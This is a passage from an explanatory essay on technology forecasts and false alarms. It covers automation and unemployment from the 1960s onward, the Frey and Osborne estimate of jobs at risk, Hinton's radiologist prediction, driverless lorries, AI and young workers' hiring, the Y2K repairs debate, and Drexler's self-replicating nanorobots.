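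The recession that followed the oil price rise of 1973 explains unemployment of 8.5% much better than the automation that The Triple Revolution warned about. The Commission had already declared that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy and not of technology. Productivity is a fairer test, because no rise in unemployment could count against the Commission's claim. If machines had been replacing people faster in the 1970s, output per hour should have grown faster, but its growth slowed.

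Tschetter (1984), in *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment*, notes that unemployment trended upward through the decade and did not return to its 1973 level after the recession. But he also found that the Bureau had underestimated 1980 employment in three successive projections. The number of people looking for work also grew faster than the forecasters expected.

The economist Wassily Leontief had spotted the real weakness in the Commission's plan when he reviewed its report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He asked how government spending could bring full employment if the money went into higher wages and prices, and he thought economists had no answer. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, and governments could no longer reduce one without worrying about the other.

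### Why the work came back

The forum post quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that shows how displaced workers find other work. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten hot dogs in buns. A new machine then halves the labour in a hot dog. If people still want only ten, 20 units of labour are enough and ten are idle. But 30 units can now make 15 hot dogs in buns. If customers buy them all, five units of labour move from hot dogs to buns, and everyone still has work.

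The example illustrates most of the general mechanism. When machines make a product cheaper, people buy more of it and more of whatever goes with it, in this case buns, which still take human labour to make. If people have had enough hot dogs, they spend the savings on something else, and other firms hire workers to supply it. Some of that spending goes on new kinds of products, which create new occupations. Electronic technicians were among the growing trades on the Commission's list.

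Each step depends on people wanting more. Between 1947 and 1965, output per hour in the American private economy rose by 81%. An industry with average productivity growth therefore had to sell 81% more to keep its workforce, and would have lost about 45% of its workers if sales had stayed the same. People do not eat 81% more food just because it is cheap, so farm workers had to leave. But people did make far more telephone calls, and Bell joked that without automatic dialling the telephone companies would have needed every woman in the country as an operator.

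A growing employer can also absorb the change without laying anyone off. Bell cited a survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, where computers had displaced only 1,628 people in three years. The agencies gave 77% of those people another job at the same level, and no more than 2% left without one.

Bank tellers are the favourite modern example. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s and took over the main part of a teller's job. The economist James Bessen, who made the case famous in the 2010s, found that the average city branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But a branch with fewer tellers was cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number in cities rose by about 43%. Together, these changes give

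13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 = 0.93,

so the new branches made up for most of the lost work. The tellers who remained spent more time advising customers and selling them other products. Official projections for 1980, made when people were talking about a cashless society, had even put the number of tellers too low. Cheap branches were not the only reason for the growth, however, because governments were also relaxing the rules on where banks could open them.

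The recovery ended when customers began to bank on their phones. The cash machine had automated one of the tellers' tasks and made the others more valuable, but the phone replaced most of what customers went to a branch to do, and banks closed many branches. The number of tellers fell from more than half a million in 2010 to well under 400,000 in the early 2020s. People who cite the tellers as proof that automation creates jobs usually leave out the decline after about 2010.

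Leontief used horses to show that the mechanism can fail completely. The United States had about 20 million of them in 1910, and their numbers had been rising since records began. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over almost everything that people had kept horses for, so no amount of government spending could have given the horses their jobs back, even though the economy kept growing. Nobody in 1966 had machines that could replace people so thoroughly, and what would happen if somebody did is a separate question.

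### Three different verdicts

Wiener's warning falls under "the machine came late". Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, mocked his prediction of "a decade or more of ruin and despair" as at least 17 years overdue. This was premature, because Wiener's letter to Reuther had allowed until 1969. But in 1969 unemployment was 3.5%, and car factories were still full of workers. The forum post attributes the error to Wiener's ignorance of economics and says he should have relied less on one argument that seemed strong to him. A commenter objects that Wiener was writing about machines that replace the human brain, which had not arrived by 2013 either. The objection is right about Wiener's claim of harm, which the 1960s did not test, but his date was still wrong.

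The Triple Revolution memorandum was another kind of false alarm, one in which the predicted harm did not happen. The Committee said that computers were already making ordinary economic remedies useless, but within two years an ordinary tax cut had worked. That success counts against the Committee's prediction, even if the tax cut averted the harm, as it presumably did by lowering unemployment. The Committee's broader claim, that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, had no deadline. Another commenter on the forum post finds some support for it in the share of American men who were working or looking for work, which fell from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70% in 2013. Longer education and longer retirement explain part of that fall, and the share of women rose by about 25 points over the same period.

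The more modest fear, that machines would destroy particular jobs, came true for some people but not for the workforce as a whole. Kennedy based his retraining speech on it, and the Commission agreed. Some displaced workers did well, including those who left the farms with a decent education. But a coal miner in Appalachia had skills that few other employers wanted, often had no other employer nearby, and gained little from the growth of office work in distant cities.

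## Forecasts of robot job losses since 2013

American unemployment stayed high for years after the financial crisis of 2008, and some economists suspected that machines were the cause, as others had in the early 1960s. In September 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation". Three years later the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, and transport experts soon warned that driverless lorries could put millions of drivers out of work.

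### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists had generally assumed that computers could replace people only in routine work, where a programmer can write down the rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machines could now learn from large datasets and take over almost any task, apart from three kinds they called bottlenecks. Robots were still clumsy with irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes. Computers were poor at creative work, partly because nobody could state clearly enough what makes a new idea valuable. They also could not read people well enough to negotiate with them, persuade them or care for them.

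Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether the best existing equipment could do each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only occupations they felt confident about.

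That left 632 others. For these they used nine O*NET ratings connected with the bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier compared each occupation's ratings with those of the labelled ones. It then gave the occupation a score, f, which was high if the occupations most like it had a 1. The score converts into a probability:

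probability of computerisation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Occupations with a probability above 70% made up 47% of American employment in 2010. Another 19% of workers were in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in occupations below 30%.

The 47% counts every job in the occupations that Frey and Osborne gave a more than 70% probability of automation, and no others, so it is not the share of jobs they expected to disappear. They also looked only at jobs that existed in 2010 and made no allowance for new ones.

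Frey and Osborne tested the program by hiding half the labels and checking whether it could recover them. It ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89% of the time. This shows that the experts labelled occupations consistently, but not that the labels were right. They acknowledged that nobody could know whether an occupation was truly automatable until somebody automated it.

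In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) later claimed one success. The experts had thought that machines could not replace waiters, but the program predicted that they could, and then Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019.

### Occupations or tasks

In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) repeated Frey and Osborne's estimate using individual workers instead of whole occupations, and found 9% of US jobs at high risk. They objected that people with the same job title do different tasks, and that most of them do at least something that is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks can do their jobs without group work or dealing with people face to face. For shop salespeople the probability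 was 92%, but only 4% can do their jobs without either.

Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers described their tasks. They matched each American to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation for that person's broad occupation. Then they estimated how the probability varied with tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a new probability for each worker. Only 9% of the Americans had a probability of 70% or more. Across the 21 countries studied, the share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

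Some of the drop from 47% to 9% probably comes from the statistical method. Predictions of this kind usually bunch closer to the middle than the figures they are meant to predict. Suppose three jobs have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 10%, so that two are above the 70% line. If the new method predicts 69%, 68% and 58%, none is above the line, although the average is still 65%.

Osborne and Frey also objected that Arntz and colleagues included sex and education among their predictors, which would make a female taxi driver with a doctorate seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They doubted that the work of cashiers or taxi drivers differs much from place to place, and pointed out that firms can simplify a job to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different work on different soils, but nearly all of them in rich countries eventually got tractors.

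These are reasonable criticisms. But neither team had independent evidence of what machines could do, because both relied on the same 70 labels.

### A forecast that its authors disowned

Most people who heard the 47% figure did not hear about the labels. Within days of publication, the blog post *As more jobs are automated* noted that almost all the coverage was about the headline figure. Other researchers applied the same probabilities to their own countries and got 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018 that people had often taken their estimates to imply "an employment apocalypse". They said their study "wasn't even a prediction" and had given no timeline.

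The paper supports much of this defence. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, because that also depended on wages, regulation and public resistance. Arntz and colleagues made a similar point about their own 9% estimate. A firm may keep its workers because the machine costs more, and workers may switch to tasks that the machine can't do.

But Frey and Osborne did make hedged predictions, which gave the press some basis for reporting a forecast. They wrote that high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected a first wave of automation to replace most transport and office support workers.

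Headlines turned the claim into a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would soon vanish. That forecast was wrong if "soon" meant within a decade. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. Frey and Osborne's own claim covers the period until about 2033, so it is too early to judge. It will be hard to judge even then, because a job can be "potentially automatable" for years without anybody automating it.

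"The Future of Employment" (2013) predicted automation too early for some jobs and too late for others. It expected lorry driving to be automated early, while jobs that needed a lot of creativity would probably be safe for decades. It also expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education. Since 2022, however, chatbots have become able to write prose and computer code, and the occupations researchers now rate as most exposed to AI tend to need a degree and pay well.

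### Hinton and the radiologists

Frey and Osborne had put most healthcare jobs among the safest, but at a conference in Toronto in November 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, a method he had helped to invent for training software on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

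The five years ended in 2021, and the ten end in November 2026. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to figures that the writer Deena Mousa collected that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by roughly 35% over the same period, so the real increase was nearer 10%, but even that suggests radiologists are still needed.

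Hinton's claim about capability was partly right. By 2017 researchers had software that they said could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have since approved hundreds of such tools. Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists kept their jobs anyway:

- Most tools look for one or a few conditions, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. They also tend to do worse in hospitals other than those that supplied their training examples.
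- Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software make a diagnosis without a doctor.
- Radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and advising other doctors. One study found that they spent only 36% of it reading images.
- Hospitals order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper to read, much as people made more telephone calls once machines could connect them.

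In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly corrects his claim about what AI could do. But his advice was about how many radiologists to train. That depends on everything the job involves and on how many scans doctors order, and he misjudged both.

The warning was a false alarm, at least about the need for new radiologists. Hospitals ignored it, so precautions don't explain the outcome. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a hospital that had heeded the warning and stopped taking trainees in 2017 would have begun to run short of radiologists in about 2022, just as demand was growing.

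### Driverless lorries

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would struggle to drive in traffic, giving the example of turning left across oncoming cars. Six years later Google announced that it had several self-driving Toyotas. Frey and Osborne used this example to show how quickly reassurances could become outdated, and wrote that lorry driving would "soon be automated". They thought that equipping a car with a detailed map of the whole road network would make navigation much simpler, and that data recorded on the same road during the last snowfall could help it drive in snow.

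Driverless lorries seemed close to reality in October 2016, when a lorry belonging to Otto, a company owned by Uber, carried beer for 120 miles along a Colorado motorway while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that rapid adoption of such lorries could make up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million drivers in America and Europe redundant by 2030. It suggested that governments could use permits to slow adoption.

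Governments hardly needed the permits, because driverless lorries were slow to arrive. Uber gave up on self-driving lorries in 2018, and Waymo, Google's sister company, put its own lorry programme aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Another American company, Aurora, began to carry freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, the lorry's manufacturer asked it to put a person back in that seat, and it did so, though only as an observer who did not drive.

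Aurora planned to have hundreds of driverless lorries by the end of 2026. The United States has about two million drivers of heavy lorries. Even if there were 500 driverless lorries, and each replaced three drivers because it never had to sleep, they would replace

500 × 3 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.075%

of those drivers. In official figures, the number of people employed to drive heavy lorries rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to just over 2 million in 2023. Haulage firms have cut jobs since then, but they did so during a long slump in freight, and too few driverless lorries were running to explain it.

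Frey and Osborne's "soon" has therefore proved wrong, because the technology arrived later than they predicted. The International Transport Forum's estimate is not yet due, but it would take an extraordinary change in the next four years for it to come true. Both sets of forecasters misjudged the engineering. A lorry that drives well on an ordinary day still has to cope with rare events such as debris, roadworks or a police officer waving it through a red light, and at motorway speed a heavy vehicle needs a long distance to stop. The effect on drivers' jobs once the machines do work remains untested. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, so drivers can no longer take much reassurance from Levy and Murnane's example of the left turn.

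### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best current evidence about jobs concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request and became popular after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far a language model could do the tasks O*NET lists for them.

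They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The gap between them is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%.

The 19% is a comparison and does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because the other occupations took on more young people. Firms hired fewer young workers in the exposed occupations but did not dismiss them more often than before. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

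The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mainly work with the model, although this second result is less clear in newer data.

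Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that none of this proves AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared the most and least exposed fifths while adjusting for some of those differences. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms the researchers could follow since 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
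|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The last figure is small enough, compared with its standard error, that it could be due to chance. Controlling for education changes the estimate most, but the change is hard to interpret. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that students learn from books, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. If graduates suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

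The gap between the most and least exposed fifths also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure should not be applied to all young Americans.

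### Remote work and interest rates

Critics proposed other causes soon after the first version of the study came out in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. This now looks unlikely, because higher rates hit occupations such as construction hardest, and those have little exposure to AI. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

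Remote work is a stronger competing explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When estimated separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. But the same occupations tend to be highly exposed to both. When the two effects were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

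The timing also supports their view. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Remote work could hurt beginners in particular because it is harder to train somebody who is not in the room.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to their payroll records and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attributed the disagreement to the data, because Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and job advertisements. They also found the gap among bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks, whose jobs are fairly exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Remote work can't explain much of the gap in those jobs.

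They reply that the fall started early because exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were partly returning to normal. By November 2022 these occupations were back roughly where they had been in 2018–19 relative to other occupations, but the fall continued for more than three years after that, so a simple return to normal is unlikely to explain the later part. Remote work remains a possible cause, since it also outlasted the pandemic, and it may have worked together with AI. Once a firm has turned a junior employee's job into written tasks that can be done from home, it can more easily give those tasks to a machine.

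SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. The falls therefore seem real, but it is still uncertain how much of them AI caused. If AI did cause most of them, the harm differs from that suffered by the handloom weavers, who at first kept their work while their earnings collapsed. Basic pay for young workers in exposed occupations has changed little, but fewer of them are being hired.

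In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The 11% fall since 2022 among the youngest workers in exposed occupations is much smaller than that, even if AI caused all of it, but his forecast runs until 2030.

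## The year 2000 computer problem

People who warned about the year 2000 problem were describing a fault that computers already had and that would take full effect on a known date, whereas those who predicted driverless lorries had to guess what machines would be able to do. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

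### How the fault worked

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To work out the age of somebody born in 1965, such a program subtracted 65 from the current year. In 1999 this gave

99 − 65 = 34,

which was right, but in 2000 it gave

00 − 65 = −65

instead of 35. The program might then print a nonsensical pension statement, reject the record, or stop because its programmer had made no provision for a negative age. Expiry dates caused trouble sooner, because a credit card valid until 00 seemed to have expired in 1900.

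The shortcut made sense in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive and programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners updated their systems (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*). But organisations went on buying software with the fault. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls that when he worked at a bank in 1986, his manager pointed out that the bank's new accounting package would start to fail in 1999. The bank refused to change its plans because the directors had already approved the package. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a very large sum on repairs.

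Date errors could stop machinery too. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an aluminium plant where a control program subtracted the day of the year (1 to 366) from 366. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the answer was 0. The program accepted only positive numbers, so it shut the plant down, which damaged equipment. That was a leap-year fault, but engineers feared that two-digit years would cause similar failures in "embedded systems", the small computers inside lifts, pumps and factory controls. Unlike the software faults they were used to, this one could affect a great many systems at once.

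### What engineers, the press and survivalists predicted

In July 1998 Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave his university a forecast that he considered fairly typical of engineers working on the problem.

| Outcome for Britain | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as long power cuts or a failure of the banking system | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some areas | 15% |
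| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

The last outcome, which he called "quite possible but don't bet on it", is closest to what happened. Engineers became calmer as they tested more equipment. By December 1999 Anderson expected that lots of things might break but few would matter. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), funded by the World Bank and working under United Nations auspices, had been predicting since September that there would be few if any serious disruptions.

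Newspapers warned of power cuts, dry taps and lost bank records. Survivalists and some religious groups expected "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase so common that people shortened it to TEOTWAWKI. Anderson noticed that journalists had given his 1997 and 1998 warnings massive coverage but found his later reassurance boring.

Some of the gloomiest forecasts came from respectable people, though. The economist Edward Yardeni predicted severe economic damage. In June 1998, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's repairs, said in January 2000 that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end without more work. His claim was conditional, so a quiet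 New Year after two years of work does not refute it.

### Repairs and their cost

The fault had a known fix, while many people say the dangers of AI have none. But organisations first had to find every place where the fault might be. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, once spoke to 60 computing directors from one group of companies. None was confident that they could rebuild the group's key programs without introducing new errors.

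Programmers could expand every year to four digits, but then they also had to change all the connected programs and databases. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. That rule would fail in 2020. Many companies bought new systems instead.

To test a system, engineers set its clock forward. When the carmaker Chrysler did this at a plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those had faults, which comes to

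832 × 0.10 × 0.04 ≈ 3

controllers. Kraft had to test all 832 to find about three, which helps to explain why the work cost so much.

Nobody knows the total cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the closing report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected most of the estimates below. IDC and Gartner are market research firms.

| Spending on repairs | Estimate | Who made it |
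|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States, public and private | about $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| World, private organisations only | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
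| World | $500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist |

The federal figure is probably the most reliable, because it covers one government's own spending. Many organisations estimated their costs by counting lines of program code and allowing about a dollar for each. But the Cooperation Center found that the cost of repairing a line fell from $1–2 in 1996 to a few pennies as automatic tools improved, so estimates based on the old price could be much too high. Some of the money bought equipment that firms would have replaced a few years later anyway. Thomas puts the world total at $300–500 billion but calls the figure "not well evidenced".

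### What failed

The most serious known failure in Britain affected pregnant women. Nine hospitals used a computer system that got women's dates of birth wrong from January 2000. A mother's age affects the chance that her baby will have Down's syndrome, so more than 150 women received wrong test results. Some high-risk women were told they needed no further tests. Thomas says the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

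Most other failures were short or trivial. Because of its own faulty repairs, the Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and received only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. A bank was one day late with $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for a hundred years.

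The Senate committee listed hundreds of incidents in dozens of countries. It could not verify each one or confirm that the date change was responsible, and some entries, such as a half-hour power cut in Nevada, may be coincidences. But organisations had no reason to publicise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many there.

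### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The lack of major computer failures at New Year 2000 could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was never real, an ambiguity known as the prevention paradox. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that we would expect to see if one were true but not the other.

| Where to look | If repairs averted a disaster | If the danger was imaginary |
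|---|---|---|
| Tests before repair | Many faults that would have done serious harm | Few faults, or harmless ones |
| Systems whose owners missed a repair | Serious failures | Little trouble |
| Countries and firms that did little | Much more trouble than elsewhere | About as little trouble as elsewhere |

Tests found many faults. British officials discovered one that would have stopped the Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing. Engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set their computers to 1 January 2000 and watched them shut down the reactor. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards that expired after 1999. The Ministry of Defence admitted the Rapier fault and Visa threatened to fine banks that didn't fix their machines, so Quiggin (2005) went too far in *Mini Y2K on the way* by dismissing reports of such tests as anecdotes that no one had reason to believe.

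But a fault found in a test would not necessarily have caused a disaster. Chrysler could presumably have opened its gates by hand. Anderson's university, which teaches students, treats patients and runs particle accelerators, surveyed all its equipment. None of the faults it found would have seriously affected its work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. For example, if an electronic door failed, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

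Tests also undermined the most frightening predictions, which depended on failures in embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, according to the Senate committee, analysis of tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can hardly account for the difference. It probably arose partly because people had used the word "failure" loosely. The Cooperation Center found that in power and telephone equipment, the word often meant that a screen or report showed wrong information while the service continued.

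Missed repairs caused failures. Some American shops that had not installed a free update charged customers more than once for the same purchase. A small haulage firm in Portland that had skipped an update could not open its accounts. Lifts and air conditioning in government buildings in Kazakhstan failed for the same reason. These cases confirm that the repairs worked, but they suggest that a typical failure was a nuisance, not a catastrophe.

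### Countries and firms that did little

Anderson saw before 2000 that differences between countries would test the warnings. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds between them, while similar companies with similar equipment in Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. He wrote that the two groups could not both be right.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, bases his case on what happened. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The Australian Treasury was puzzled at the time that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call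 for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its data for 1999, but the country's essential services kept running. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Defenders of the repairs dispute this on several grounds.

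One possible reason the unprepared countries had so little trouble is that they depended less on computers. The Cooperation Center adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems, using telephone lines as a rough guide. Thomas quotes the results for 1999, when the United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. On this measure Italy made a substantial effort, about half that of the United States. However, most American spending came before 1999. IDC's total of $134 billion is nearly $800 per line, and Italy can't have spent much before its committee had met. Quiggin also points out that Italy had computers everywhere, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since the fault was most common in old programs. Lower dependence may explain why little happened in very poor countries, but it doesn't explain Italy's case well.

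The argument about shared repairs is better. When a manufacturer corrected its software for American customers, Italian customers could use the correction too. Late starters also had cheaper tools, and knew from other people's tests which equipment was safe to ignore. If so, comparing Italy with the United States understates how much the repairs helped, because Italy benefited from American work. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have saved money by waiting too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but it implies that the repairs were of some use. Somebody had to go first, and the countries that depended most on computers had the most to lose by waiting. Sharing could not have corrected programs that an Italian bank or ministry had written for itself, though the new tools made those cheaper to repair.

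The Senate committee adds that outsiders underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations set their clocks back, which delayed the problem without fixing it.

Finally, small firms may have had faults and quickly repaired them. In surveys before the New Year, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had problems with the date change, and the public had heard of almost none of these problems. Quiggin replies that he recommended exactly this approach, called fix on failure, and he is right about most small firms. But it works only if somebody notices the failure, and the hospital computers went on producing believable wrong answers. It also requires enough programmers. One broken payroll program is easy to fix, but it would have been much harder if thousands of large organisations had needed the same scarce specialists in the same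 week. Quiggin expected failures to be spread over many months, because accounting years start at different times, which would have eased the shortage.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that consultants, suppliers and headline writers exaggerated the threat. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that it was right to repair critical systems that depended on correct dates. Even Italy repaired some of its critical systems. The comparison between countries is therefore good evidence that much of the other work was unnecessary, but it can't show what would have happened if the large banks and government departments had done nothing, because nearly all of them made some repairs.

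The prediction that embedded chips would bring down industrial society was a false alarm, and so was the prediction of widespread failures among small firms. People had also warned about large financial and administrative systems. Tests found real faults in these systems, and correcting them probably averted harm, though how much is unknown. Australia estimated that it had spent A$12 billion on the problem, but its government published only a 17-page account of the work, with no comparison of costs and benefits.

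### How the paradox can excuse any failed warning

Anyone whose prediction fails can credit a precaution that somebody took. Quiggin noticed that this made it safe for officials to recommend repairs. If nothing went wrong, they could say the repairs had worked, and if something did, they could say they had been right to worry. An official who recommended waiting would get little thanks for saving money and a lot of blame for any breakdown, perhaps in court. So few people inside large organisations had a reason to question the spending.

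The excuse that precautions prevented a disaster is credible only if they could have stopped the harm, if enough people took them to matter, and if those who didn't take them did worse. By that standard, Koskinen's claim that the repairs prevented disaster is partly supported for large office systems, though "the end of the world" is still a great exaggeration. The survivalists can't say that repairs saved everyone, because they had argued that embedded chips were too numerous and too deeply buried in equipment to be repaired in time. Similarly, Taskforce 2000 told people to stay away from Italy because the country was not ready. Even if late repairs did protect Italy, the advice was wrong about how ready it was.

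People also make the opposite mistake and cite the case as proof that experts always exaggerate. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, observes that self-described sceptics about global warming mostly went along with the repairs before 2000. After the date passed quietly, they began citing the episode as a reason to ignore climate scientists. He and Thomas disagree about how much of the repair money was wasted, but both reject using the episode this way. Quiggin points out that governments spent the money after almost no proper research into the danger, whereas scientists had studied the climate for decades.

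## Self-replicating nanorobots

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that machines too small to see could destroy life on Earth by making copies of themselves. Unlike the year 2000 problem, which was a fault in computers people already owned, his warning was about machines that nobody had built, and nobody has built one since. It is therefore the closest of the seven cases to the warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The people who raised the alarm about nanorobots were technically educated, and some of them later warned about AI.

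### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined an "assembler", a molecular machine with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm would take molecules from a conveyor and press them into place, following instructions on a tape. With the right tape, assemblers could build almost anything, including rocket engines and more assemblers. He called a system that could copy itself and its tape a "replicator".

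Drexler allowed a replicator a billion atoms, several times as many as he thought it needed. He supposed that it could put a million atoms in place every second, which is about as fast as a quick enzyme works. Copying itself would then take

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy would also make copies, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there would be

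2^36 ≈ 69 billion.

If the doubling continued, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler immediately added that the bottle of chemicals in which he had imagined them would run dry long before that. COMPUTE! (1987), a home computer magazine, repeated the calculation but had the replicators use "air or mud" instead of a bottle of chemicals.

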